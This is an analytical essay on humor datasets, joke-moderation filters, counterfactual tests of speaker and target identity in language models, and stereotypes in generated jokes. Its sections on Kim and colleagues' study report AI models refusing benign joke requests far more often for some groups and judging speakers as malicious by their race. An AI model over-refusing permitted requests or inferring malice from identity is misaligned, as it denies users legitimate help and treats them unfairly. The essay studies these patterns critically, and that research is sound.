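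Twenty Americans rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. They said whether the author meant it to be funny, whether it was generally offensive, and whether it offended them personally or on someone else's behalf. For each yes, they gave a rating from 1 to 5. Raters who recognized a joke but didn't understand it could answer "I don't get it."

The organizers then reduced the twenty answers to a few labels. A text counted as humorous if at least half the raters thought its author meant it to be. Its humor score was the average of the funniness ratings, with "I don't get it" counted as 0. Its offense score was the average of all twenty ratings of general offense, with each "no" counted as 0. The organizers did not use the ratings of personal offense, though these were the most likely to show how a joke's targets felt about it.

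Raters agreed least about how funny a text was. Meaney and her colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.74 for whether a text was meant as a joke, 0.52 for how offensive it was, and 0.12 for how funny it was. Some of the agreement about offense probably came from easy cases, since 42% of the texts had an offense score of zero, according to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a report by one of the competing teams.

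The raters didn't know who was telling the joke, and they rated it alone, both of which are unusual for jokes. *'That's Not Funny!' Standing Up Against Disparaging Humor*, by Thomas, McGarty and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students laughed more at recorded jokes when they thought the laughter on the tape came from fellow students than when they thought it came from supporters of a political party they didn't identify with. To judge the joke about a Finn's shoes, a HaHackathon rater would have had to imagine the teller and the audience, and twenty raters might each have imagined them differently.

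### What the HaHackathon systems predicted

The winning system recognized humorous texts with 98% accuracy, and a simple system built on BERT, an early language model, reached 91%. The task was fairly easy because jokes have recognizable forms.

Predicting how funny people would find a joke was much harder. The organizers scored these predictions by root mean square error, an average error that gives extra weight to large misses. Nearly all the jokes had similar scores, with an average of 2.24 on the five-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.56, so guessing 2.24 every time would have given an error of about 0.56 points. The best system's error was 0.50, only about a tenth lower than that.

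The best system for predicting offense had an error of 0.41 over all the texts, but its error was 0.26 on tweets, most of which offended almost nobody, and 0.76 on texts from the joke collection. So the systems were least accurate on the jokes, which are the texts a moderator would most need help with.

Many of the worst errors involved irony. In one joke, the question is why Black people eat fried chicken, and the answer is "Because it tastes good." The question sets up a stereotype that the answer doesn't use. Raters didn't find the joke very offensive, but the ten best systems tended to rate jokes like this as highly offensive, presumably because they had learned that a question about a racial group usually comes before an insult. A moderator who used such a system would remove some jokes that make fun of prejudice.

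The organizers also asked the teams to predict which jokes people would disagree about. They called a joke controversial if its funniness ratings varied more than those of the median joke in the training data. The top-ranked system was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Five of the ten best teams had exactly the scores a system would get by calling every joke controversial. The task measured disagreement about funniness rather than offense, but the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict from the text alone where audiences will divide.

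### How an average hides a split

The University of Edinburgh's page *HaHackathon Semeval2021* describes a competition to predict how funny and offensive a text would be "for an average user," though for some jokes there may be no such user.

Suppose ten people rate how offensive two jokes are on a scale from 0 to 5. All ten give the first joke 2.5. Five give the second joke 0, and the other five give it 5. Both jokes average 2.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The first joke mildly bothers everyone, while the second seems harmless to half the audience and outrageous to the other half. A moderator who removes every joke with an average rating above a set limit will remove both or keep both, whatever the limit is.

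The problem is worse when the people who object are a small minority. If one rater in twenty belongs to the target group and gives the joke a 5, while the others give it 0, the average is 0.25. If the group makes up 1% of the population, about four in five random panels of twenty raters will include none of its members.

*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the HaHackathon organizers, divides the original ratings by the raters' sex and age. Women tended to find a joke less funny if they thought it was generally offensive. Men showed almost no such link and found jokes less funny only when they were personally offended. The link between offense and lower funniness was strongest among the oldest raters, who also gave higher offense ratings than the young. This contradicts the popular idea that young people are the most easily offended.

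The differences between the sexes were real but small on average. Men's average funniness rating was higher than women's in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Men's rating of personal offense was higher in 41%. The gap was much wider on some jokes. Women gave a pun about a Jewish pirate in mourning an average offense rating of 1.0 and men gave it 2.1, although both rated it 1.6 for funniness. In the 40 texts where men and women differed most, the men were more often offended by jokes about religion and the women by jokes about LGBT people. But each of these averages comes from about ten people, and Meaney and colleagues picked the widest gaps from thousands of texts, so some of those gaps are probably due to chance.

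### Hurtful humor in Spanish

Two years after HaHackathon, a Spanish competition treated humor as a way to spread prejudice because, according to UNED's *HUHU*, humor usually "evades moral judgement." The dataset has 3,449 Spanish tweets about women and feminists, LGBT people, immigrants and racial minorities, or overweight people. Every tweet is prejudiced, according to the organizers' announcement, IberLEF's *HUrtful HUmour*. Teams had to predict which tweets were also meant to be funny, which groups each tweet was about, and how prejudiced it was on average.

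Using only prejudiced tweets separates two questions that HaHackathon had mixed together: whether a tweet is prejudiced and whether it is a joke. This would help researchers compare prejudiced jokes with plain insults, as Ford did in his experiments. But a system trained only on these tweets gets no examples of harmless jokes about immigrants, so it can't learn to tell them from harmful ones. Telling harmless jokes from harmful ones is the harder and more common problem for a chatbot deciding whether to write a birthday joke about Germans.

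### Tests of current language models

The systems in both competitions are now outdated. They were mostly small models that teams trained on the organizers' labels, whereas a company today can ask a general language model whether a joke is harmful. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way on 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes, as well as on memes and videos. Seven volunteers labeled every item, and the majority vote set the final label. They also marked harm as explicit if it was obvious from the words, or implicit if a reader needed background knowledge to see it.

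OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on written jokes. It agreed with the volunteers on 90% of the English ones and 83% of the Arabic ones. In English it found 88% of the implicitly harmful jokes and 90% of the explicitly harmful ones, but in Arabic it found 72% and 86%. A company that tested its filter only on English text would therefore overestimate how well the filter protects Arabic speakers. GPT-5.2 did worse on memes, catching 88% of the explicitly harmful English memes but only half of the implicitly harmful ones.

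A specialized model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, caught about 95% of the harmful Arabic jokes, more than any other model. But its labels matched the volunteers' on only 56% of all the Arabic jokes, which implies that it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the safe ones.

The labels are open to question. Sharshar and colleagues define a joke as harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone, but their instructions to the volunteers are broader and include any sexual, violent, racial or religious theme "capable of causing discomfort." One of their examples of explicit harm is a pun about a student who takes Viagra before an exam, which is crude but doesn't disparage any group. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable, even though they conflict with the instructions. Majority voting also gives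 the same label to a joke that four of the seven volunteers found harmful and a joke that all seven did.

### A filter on a million messages

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose that 1% of a million messages are disparaging jokes, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 disparaging jokes and 49,500 of the other 990,000 messages. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged messages are disparaging jokes.

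The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

where p is the share of messages that are disparaging jokes, c is the share of these that the filter catches, and w is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. When p is small, w matters more than c. If the filter caught every disparaging joke, the share of correct flags would rise only from 15% to 17%. To make half of its flags correct while still catching 90%, the company would have to reduce w from 5% to 0.9%.

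Benchmarks hide this problem because so many of their examples are harmful. More than half of the English jokes in Sharshar and colleagues' test are harmful. The table applies that test's error rates, calculated from the published scores, to the same million messages.

| Filter | Disparaging jokes caught | Other messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
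| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, English | 89% | 7.6% | 8,900 | 76,000 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 63% | 0.8% | 6,300 | 8,300 | 43% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did poorly in the test, and Sharshar and colleagues criticize it for being too permissive. They prioritize catching harmful jokes because they consider missing one a more serious mistake than flagging a safe joke. But Gemini 3 Pro wrongly flagged only about 8 of the 917 safe English jokes, while GPT-5.2 flagged about 70. A platform that automatically removes flagged posts might well prefer Gemini 3 Pro despite its lower score.

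Those error rates won't transfer exactly to a real platform. Most messages there aren't jokes, and either model would probably flag a smaller share of them than of the safe jokes in the test. But those safe jokes were supposed to avoid sensitive themes, so a Finn's affectionate joke about Finns may be harder to classify than most of them.

Wrong flags waste reviewers' time even if the filter doesn't remove anything itself. If a human reviewer spends ten seconds on each of the 58,500 flagged messages in the invented example, the review takes about 160 hours, most of it spent on harmless messages. If the platform removes flagged messages without review, it removes 49,500 harmless ones.

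The same filter would do much better on chatbot requests for jokes about a group. If half of those requests were for disparaging jokes and the error rates stayed the same, 95% of its flags would be correct. But its error rates would probably be higher, because the harmless requests would look more like the harmful ones.

### Separate audiences, reported disagreement and questions

A developer can address these problems by training a system to predict each audience's rating separately. The system might predict that a joke about Finns will get an offense rating of 0.5 from Americans in general and 3 from Finns. The editor of a company newsletter with Finnish readers could then give more weight to the Finns' predicted rating.

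This takes many more ratings. HaHackathon's twenty ratings per text come to two or three for each combination of sex and age group, so Meaney and colleagues didn't attempt a full analysis of the combinations. To get twenty ratings from each of those eight groups, the organizers would have needed 1.6 million ratings instead of about 200,000, and adding religion or nationality would have required even more. The platform also has to know who will read the joke, which may mean collecting or guessing sensitive facts about its users. And a group's average can be as misleading as the overall average. Men and women differed so little on most HaHackathon texts that a person's sex is a poor predictor of how that person will react.

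A cheaper approach is to report how far people disagree. Some competitions already reward systems for this. DETESTS-Dis' *Evaluation & Results* describes one that compares a system's answer with the share of raters who said yes, using a measure called cross-entropy:

penalty = −[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

Here s is the share of raters who said yes, and q is the share the system predicted. If half the raters object to a joke, the penalty is 0.69 when the system predicts 50% and 1.52 when it predicts 95%. The system therefore gets the lowest penalty by predicting the actual split, whereas under a majority vote it would have to predict either yes or no.

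A system can report how much raters disagree by using the individual ratings that developers often collect and then average, but it needs a fair number of raters. With twenty, an even split could reflect a true share anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from carelessness. HaHackathon discarded 301 of 2,364 batches of ratings because the raters had failed a basic check that they were following instructions. A reported split also doesn't show which raters are on each side. If 5% of raters object to a joke about Finns, they may be the only Finns who saw it, or they may be people who object to everything. A moderator can send divided cases to a human reviewer, but that means paying the reviewer.

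In a conversation, a model can also ask who will hear the joke, as a ghostwriter would. The answer would help it write a better joke. It can't get this information from either of the other approaches, because the raters never had it.

Questioning every user who asks for such jokes mostly delays people who mean no harm. If 95 of every 100 have a harmless purpose, the model delays those 95 to learn about the other five, who can lie. For a joke as mild as the one about shoes, the question may annoy more people than the joke would. Asking makes more sense when the answer would change what the model writes, for instance when the user mentions a speech but not the audience.

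A moderation system usually can't ask the author, because the joke is already public and the author may not answer for days. It can look at the author's profile and the replies, though this intrudes somewhat on privacy and takes computing time. Finding that the author of a joke about Finns lives in Helsinki is useful, but many people there aren't Finns, and many Finns live elsewhere.

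## How models respond when speaker and target are swapped

A moderator or chatbot that knows who is telling a joke still has to use that fact sensibly. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested how models use it by swapping the identities in a request or a joke and leaving the other words unchanged. For example, they asked for a wealthy person's joke about a poor person, then for a poor person's joke about a wealthy one.

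Swapping speaker and target is a method that comes from counterfactual fairness, a standard that Matt Kusner and others proposed in 2017. A system meets the standard if changing only a sensitive attribute, such as someone's race, doesn't change the output. An employer could test a hiring program by changing the sex on an application and checking whether the score changes. Jokes are harder to judge because many people think it matters who is joking about whom. If a model responds differently after the swap, it is reacting to identity, but that reaction isn't necessarily wrong.

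The five models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and xAI's Grok 4. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results mainly show how models behaved in 2024 and 2025.

### Eighty requests in both directions

For the refusal task, Kim and colleagues wrote 80 requests with blanks for the speaker and the target. Half are openly malicious, such as a request for a one-liner that mocks the target's appearance. The other half are benign, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about the target's funny habits. They filled the blanks with 33 identities from ten categories, including race, religion, disability, wealth and profession, and paired identities only within the same category. This gave 121 combinations of speaker and target, including 33 in which the speaker jokes about their own group. They also gave each model every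 request with the speaker left out.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. A joke with an added warning counted as compliance, while an uplifting answer to a request for mockery counted as a refusal, even if the model never said it was refusing. A human expert checked 1,540 of these judgments and agreed with 97% of them.

The asymmetric refusal rate is the gap between the two directions:

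asymmetric refusal rate = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

RR(A→B) is the share of requests the model refuses when the speaker belongs to group A and the target to group B. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap, 67.5 percentage points, for wealthy and poor people. Out of 80 requests, it refused 54 more when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed.

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that models refused privileged speakers' jokes "up to 67.5% more often", which is a much smaller claim than a gap of 67.5 percentage points. If a model refused 40 requests in one direction, 67.5% more would be 67 in the other. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap was 54 out of 80 requests. Even if it refused all 80 requests for jokes about poor people, it refused only 26 for jokes about wealthy people, so it refused jokes about poor people at least three times as often.

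The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the pairs with the largest gaps in their categories. Models generally refused more when the first group joked about the second.

| Speaker and target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
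| White, Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| American, Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Male, female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist, Jewish | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Kim and colleagues included Grok 4 because xAI trained it with fewer restrictions. Its gap for wealthy and poor people was three requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. For White and Black people, the gap was 20 requests, more than Claude 3.5 Haiku's 13. So whatever made Grok 4 more permissive about wealth and body size did not remove its caution about race.

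A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is fair or relaxed. The gap is zero whether a model refuses every joke or none. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had a small gap for race because it treated Black and White targets alike, or because it refused nearly everything in both directions.

Models also differed in how they refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave a flat refusal, while DeepSeek-Reasoner tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o did both, in proportions that depended on who was joking about whom. Its published percentages are consistent with 75 refusals out of 80 for a White speaker's jokes about Black people and 40 out of 80 for the reverse. About 63% of the refusals in the first group were flat, compared with 25% in the second. Nearly half of the refusals in the second group came with a substitute joke, a larger share than in the first.

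### Whether the speaker or the target makes the difference

Swapping the roles changes the speaker and the target at the same time. If a model refuses a wealthy person's joke about the poor, it may be objecting to the wealthy speaker, or it may refuse jokes about poor people whoever tells them. Kim and colleagues separate these with a second measure, the speaker effect:

speaker effect (A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

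RR(B) is the refusal rate when the request names the target but no speaker. A positive speaker effect means that the model refuses more once it knows who is speaking. Combining the two formulas splits the gap into two parts:

RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [speaker effect (A→B) − speaker effect (B→A)]

The first bracket depends only on the targets, and the second only on the speakers. For wealthy and poor people, no model had a significant speaker effect. With 80 requests per side, a difference of up to about 15 points can fall short of significance. But even two effects of that size would explain less than half of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 67.5-point gap, so most of it must come from the target. Claude 3.5 Haiku was protecting poor people from jokes in general, so it would be misleading to say that it held wealthy speakers to a stricter standard.

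Speaker effects between groups were weak overall. Of 440 comparisons, 36 were statistically significant, and about 22 would be expected by chance. Most of the 36 were reductions, and several fit the idea that models tolerate punching up. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner's refusal rate for jokes about able-bodied people was 30 percentage points lower when the speaker was blind. Other results don't fit that idea. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more cautious when a Christian joked about Hindus, but also when a Hindu or a Muslim joked about Christians. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for jokes about fat people was 21 points lower when the speaker was skinny.

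The speaker's identity mattered much more when the speaker belonged to the target group. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 36 points lower for jokes about White people when the speaker was White, and 28 points lower for jokes about Black people when the speaker was Black. For most groups, every model except Grok 4 refused significantly less often when the speaker was a member. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so even for men and wealthy people. Thai and colleagues found that human audiences also favored speakers from the target group.

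Another experiment, which left out the speaker, supports the view that targets account for most of the gap. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, most of which were not for jokes, and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. GPT-4o, however, showed no significant differences by gender.

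### Harmless requests that models refused

Half of Kim and colleagues' requests are benign, so any refusal rate above 50% must include some over-refusal. Averaged over the four models other than Grok 4, the refusal rate was 73% for a Christian's jokes about Muslims and 60% for a Muslim's jokes about Christians. The models therefore refused at least 46% of the benign requests for jokes about Muslims and at least 20% of those for jokes about Christians. For an American's jokes about Chinese people, the refusal rate was 71%, so the minimum is 42%. The actual shares are higher if the models complied with any malicious requests.

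The same reasoning applies to the gap for wealthy and poor people. Only 40 of the 80 requests are malicious, so malicious requests can account for at most 40 of the 54 extra refusals. At least 14 came from non-malicious requests, such as those for a harmless observation about the target's spending habits.

Some of these refusals may have been failed attempts to write the joke. If a model wrote a friendly joke but left out the target, GPT-4o could count the request as unfulfilled. Such failures should affect both directions about equally, so they inflate the refusal rates more than the gaps between them.

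The requests also differ from most of what people ask for. Nearly all of them name two groups and no particular person, and many ask for a joke "from" a member of a group, which makes the speaker a character rather than the user. Someone who wanted a joke for a German friend's birthday would mention the friend. Such details might make a model more permissive, but these requests don't test that.

### The same joke from a different speaker

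In a second task, the models judged jokes instead of writing them. Each prompt described one person telling a joke to another, such as a White speaker and a Black listener, and the model had to call the speaker's intent benign, malicious or uncertain. The researchers used 400 jokes that mention no social group and 737 disparaging jokes from the HaHackathon collection. They scored malicious as 1, uncertain as 0 and benign as −1, then averaged the difference between the two directions over all the jokes:

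bias(A, B) = average of [V(A→B) − V(B→A)]

V is the score for a joke, and the arrow now points from speaker to listener. The result can range from −2 to 2, and a positive number means the model rates the joke as more malicious when A is the speaker.

Even when the jokes mentioned no group, the models on average judged 46% of them malicious when an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, and 21% when the roles were reversed. For a wealthy speaker and a poor listener, the figures were 52% and 31%. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a quarter of the jokes were aggressive and at someone else's expense, and a remark about clumsiness might be crueler to a disabled listener.

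The results for jokes about third parties are harder to explain. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models judged it malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when a Black speaker told it to a White listener. People in Thai and colleagues' second study seem to have given a Black man no special license to joke about Asians, but these models either judged the Black speaker more leniently or judged the White speaker especially harshly.

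The Santiago experiment could justify expecting more harm when a White speaker tells a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, but the models were judging intent. In that experiment, jokes about gay men also made prejudice against other groups seem more acceptable, so a Black listener might reasonably take the joke as a bad sign for himself. Kim and colleagues also swapped speaker and listener together, so we can't tell which change the models were reacting to. Testing jokes between two White people and between two Black people would have helped.

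On average, the bias was 1.7 to 4 times as large for these third-party jokes as for jokes that mentioned no group. Grok's bias was among the largest, although the researchers used a different, faster version of Grok 4 here. Evidently, a model that rarely refuses can still judge speakers by their identity.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave each person two identities. With a poor man and a rich woman, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated malice higher when the woman was speaking (a bias of 0.31), so it apparently gave wealth more weight than sex. GPT-4o showed a bias in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

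The models rarely answered "uncertain", even though the prompts gave only a label or two for each person. The format encouraged guessing, since the models had to answer in two words with no explanation. But a platform that adds the author's profile to its moderation prompt may create a similar situation. The profile could help the model recognize a Finn's joke about Finns as affectionate, but it could also lead the model to judge a White user's harmless pun as malicious.

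### Friends, bosses and subordinates

For the third task, each model played the listener and replied to the joke in character. GPT-4o then gave the reply two scores from 1 to 5, one for how warmly the listener took the joke and one for how alert the listener was to possible offense. The researchers varied whether the two people were friends or a boss and a subordinate. They divided identities into privileged ones, such as White, male and rich, and marginalized ones, such as Black, female and poor.

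| Relationship | Privileged speaker, marginalized listener | Marginalized speaker, privileged listener | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 3.41 | 3.99 | 0.58 |
| Boss to subordinate | 3.17 | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| Subordinate to boss | 2.67 | 3.25 | 0.58 |

The numbers are average scores for how warmly the listener took the joke. Friends took jokes best, and bosses took their subordinates' jokes worst. Rank and friendship moved the scores by about the same amount in both directions, and the gap in the last column stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. This doesn't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that workplace rank amplifies the effect of privilege and friendship weakens it.

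Listeners took a boss's joke better than a subordinate's, although people in the survey by Hemmasi and colleagues judged supervisors' jokes more harshly than coworkers'. A subordinate may laugh politely at a joke he hates, and a model that plays him well would do the same. The score measures only the reply, so it can't show whether the listener liked the joke or was being cautious.

For the same reason, the abstract's claim that models rated some jokes "up to 1.5 points higher in social harm" needs to be read carefully. Nobody was harmed, and no model rated harm directly. The scores also include some answers in which the model declined the task. In one published example, the model said it didn't feel comfortable with the task, and GPT-4o gave this answer the lowest score for warmth, as if the listener had rejected the joke.

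Human raters checked 400 of the replies, half from each direction. They found a gap of 0.78 where GPT-4o found 1.16, so GPT-4o overstated the gap by about half on this sample, which included only people with ten listed identities each. The human ratings show that the replies differed, but because the raters scored the models' replies and not the jokes, the ratings don't show that human listeners would have reacted as the models did.

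The division into privileged and marginalized is crude, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't account for country. The collection of disparaging jokes is also lopsided, with 119 about Black people and none about White or rich people, because the researchers couldn't find enough of those.

### What is known about newer models

No one seems to have published a test that swaps speaker and target on current models. The nearest evidence suggests newer models refuse harmless requests much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a September safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, gives refusal rates for benign requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and 0.34% of them in Anthropic's chat app.

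If models refuse requests for friendly jokes about groups just as rarely, the gap on benign requests must have almost disappeared, because two refusal rates near zero can't be far apart. But Anthropic does not report separate results for jokes, and the low average could hide a higher refusal rate for a few groups. The average also doesn't cover malicious requests, where a model could still refuse to mock the poor but agree to mock the rich.

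Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an earlier test that swapped political viewpoints instead of social groups. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposing viewpoints, including some requests for funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the prompts, Meta's Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers for even-handedness, giving 94% to its own, 97% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 66% to Llama 4's. These scores don't show whether a model is even-handed about social groups, because it could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still treat jokes about Muslims and Christians differently.

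Newer models almost never refuse to classify offensive jokes. When Sharshar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on jokes and memes, each returned a blocked or empty answer for well under 1% of them. This low refusal rate matters for moderation, but a model that labels a joke may still refuse to write it.

### Whether the difference is a mistake

Kim and colleagues want models to apply one standard to requests for jokes, regardless of who is speaking and who is targeted. A model should refuse to write a malicious joke whether a gay speaker is targeting straight people or a straight speaker is targeting gay people, and it should write the friendly version in both cases. When a model judges what a joke means, though, they think it would be wrong to ignore identity, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom. They want the model to consider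 the whole situation and admit when it doesn't know enough.

These two positions are in tension. If a joke means something worse when a wealthy person tells it about a poor one, that could also be a reason to refuse it more readily. The researchers would presumably answer that open malice is reason enough to refuse, regardless of the groups involved. That answer works for a request to attack someone for being stupid, but less well for the many requests that are a little unkind.

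People who favor extra protection for some groups argue that disparaging jokes harm those groups more. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a news article about chatbots and politics, quotes the researcher Budak, who calls neutrality "only one of the values that we actually care about" and worries more about harm to people who are already vulnerable. Ford's experiments give this view some support, since jokes seemed to release prejudice only against groups whose acceptance is unsettled. Nobody has shown that jokes about the wealthy have a similar effect. Because the refusal gap depends mostly on the target rather than the speaker, a developer can defend much of it as protection without claiming that wealthy people are malicious.

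But the models' refusals only loosely match how vulnerable a group is. Khorramrouz and Levy found that every model they tested protected Taoists least of any religious group, although Taoists have little power in the West. Models may be responding to how often people argue about a group in the training data. A pattern learned that way would stay the same across countries, even though a group's standing varies between them.

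Protecting a group is also a poor reason to refuse friendly jokes about its members. If a model won't write a lighthearted joke about a blind man's habits, friends using it to write a sketch that teases everyone in their circle have to leave him out. Kim and colleagues describe two such harms: people lose access to a creative tool, and some groups disappear from what it produces.

People who want models to treat groups equally disagree about whether to restrict models more or less. Khorramrouz and Levy want every group to have the same protection. In one of their examples, a model refuses to list stereotypes about Mexicans but lists them for the French, and they would have it refuse both. OpenAI had already warned in its GPT-4 system card that refusing to write discriminatory content about one group but not another can itself worsen disparities. Others want users to have the same freedom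 whichever group they ask about. Anthropic argues that a model that engages with some political views but not others fails to respect the user's independence, and a user who gets a joke about Americans but not about Chinese people could make a similar complaint.

A defender of unequal refusal might argue that otherwise identical requests about different groups carry different risks. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who ask for a joke about one group are hostile to it, compared with five of every 100 for another group. Without other evidence of intent, requests about the first group warrant more caution. But refusing all of them would turn away 80 harmless people to stop 20 hostile ones. Nobody has measured these shares for real users. The argument is also weak for most of Kim and colleagues' requests, which state whether the joke should be friendly or cruel.

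The gap on benign requests was large, and it is hard to defend on any of these views. On malicious requests, a stricter rule for jokes about poor people could be justified if such jokes do more harm, which is plausible but poorly established. The models' tendency to infer more malice from a White speaker's joke about Chinese people has the least support, because it relies on a guess about one person based on his race.

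A single standard also has a drawback. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model agrees to stereotype a wealthy person's intelligence for a meme and writes about a rich man who asks a shop assistant which aisle the Wi-Fi is in. A model that refused every request to stereotype someone's intelligence would refuse this one too, though it is hard to think of anyone the joke would hurt.

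## What models write when they are asked to be funny

When a model complies with a request for a joke, stereotypes are an easy source of punchlines. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models add stereotypes without being asked and whether the resulting jokes score as funnier.

### Ten thousand jokes without their punchlines

The researchers used a classifier to search about 540,000 Reddit jokes for ones that relied on a stereotype. They removed the punchlines and threw out any setup that the classifier still flagged as stereotypical, then drew 10,000 setups from the rest. If a model's completed joke relied on a stereotype, the model had probably added it in the punchline.

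Six models then completed each setup five times, producing 300,000 jokes in total. Three were OLMo 2 models of different sizes, two came from Mistral, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can download these models, and all are small by today's standards. The prompt asked for a completion of fewer than 50 words that made the whole joke funny. One OLMo 2 punchline combined the stereotype of the drunken Irishman with a pun on the word "bar."

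Dogra and colleagues trained a model to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit and used the prediction as the joke's humor score. They used two existing classifiers to score stereotypicality, meaning how far the joke relies on a stereotype, and toxicity, meaning how hateful or abusive it is. They also asked a general language model to rate each joke on three-step scales, such as "not funny," "amusing" and "hilarious."

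The classifier detected stereotypes in 55% of the completed jokes, and the language model detected them in 58%. The share is probably much lower for ordinary requests, because every setup came from a joke whose original punchline used a stereotype. Few other punchlines may fit some of these setups, and the models may have seen the original jokes in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which jokes score well than about how often models write stereotypical ones.

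### Picking the funniest of five

Many humor systems write several jokes and show the user only the one that a scoring model rates highest:

chosen joke = the joke j with the highest humor score H(j)

This rule doesn't penalize stereotypes, so a stereotype that raises a joke's humor score can only help it win. In an invented example, a model completes the setup "My neighbor dropped a penny down a drain."

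| Invented completion | Stereotype? | Invented humor score |
|---|---|---|
| "He made a wish first, to be safe." | No | 0.80 |
| "The sewer is now worth a penny more." | No | 0.70 |
| "His bank calls it a liquid asset." | No | 0.85 |
| "He says he'll miss it." | No | 0.60 |
| "He's Scottish, so the road reopens in March." | Yes | 0.90 |

Only one completion in five uses a stereotype, but it is the only one the user sees. If the scorer rates stereotypical jokes even slightly higher on average, users will see them disproportionately often, because selecting the top-scoring completion amplifies a small advantage. Suppose one of five completions is stereotypical and scores follow a bell curve. If stereotypical completions score the same as the others on average, one is selected 20% of the time. If they score half a standard deviation higher, that rises to about 33%. With fifty completions, ten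 of them stereotypical, it rises to about 43%, because the selected completion comes from the top of the range, where a small difference in averages has the most effect.

The advantage in the experiment was probably smaller than that. In the language model's ratings, the correlation between stereotypicality and humor was only 0.10, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. An advantage of that size would raise the share of stereotypical winners from 20% to about 25% when the system picks one of five.

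Dogra and colleagues studied selection by taking the highest-scoring completion of each setup and comparing the scores of stereotypical winners with those of other winners. They describe this as similar to a matched comparison, since the model wrote several punchlines for the same setup. But each setup has only one winner, so the stereotypical winners and the others come from different setups. Some setups may be better and also invite stereotypes. A more direct test would compare each winner with the other four completions of the same setup.

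### How much higher the stereotypical jokes scored

Across all six models, winners with a strong stereotype had an average humor score of 0.891, 7% higher than the 0.834 average for winners without one. Severely toxic winners also scored about 7% higher than non-toxic ones. The abstract reports gains of 10% to 21%, but those are the largest found for individual models. The top of that range comes from Mistral Small, whose mildly toxic jokes scored 20% higher than its non-toxic ones. Its severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher.

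The scorer predicts the logarithm of a joke's upvotes, so a score 20% higher doesn't mean the joke is 20% funnier. Its typical error was about 0.68, roughly twelve times the gap in scores between strongly stereotypical winners and those without a stereotype. The scorer will therefore often be wrong about which of two jokes Reddit users would prefer, though averages over thousands of jokes can still be reliable.

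The language model's ratings were very generous. It rated 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, but also 69% of jokes with no stereotype and 68% of jokes with a subtle one. Strongly stereotypical jokes made up 18% of the jokes it rated hilarious and 18% of those it rated not funny, but only 6% of those it rated merely amusing. By these ratings, a strong stereotype could make an amusing joke hilarious but did not keep a joke from failing. The ratings were more strongly linked to toxicity. The model rated 62% of non-toxic jokes hilarious, compared with 91% of mildly toxic and 83% of severely toxic ones.

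The kind of stereotype mattered too. For the middle-sized OLMo 2 model, Dogra and colleagues broke the humor scores down by subject.

| What the joke did | Average humor score |
|---|---|
| Stereotyped a gender | 0.780 |
| Stereotyped a religion | 0.747 |
| Mentioned a group without stereotyping it | 0.746 |
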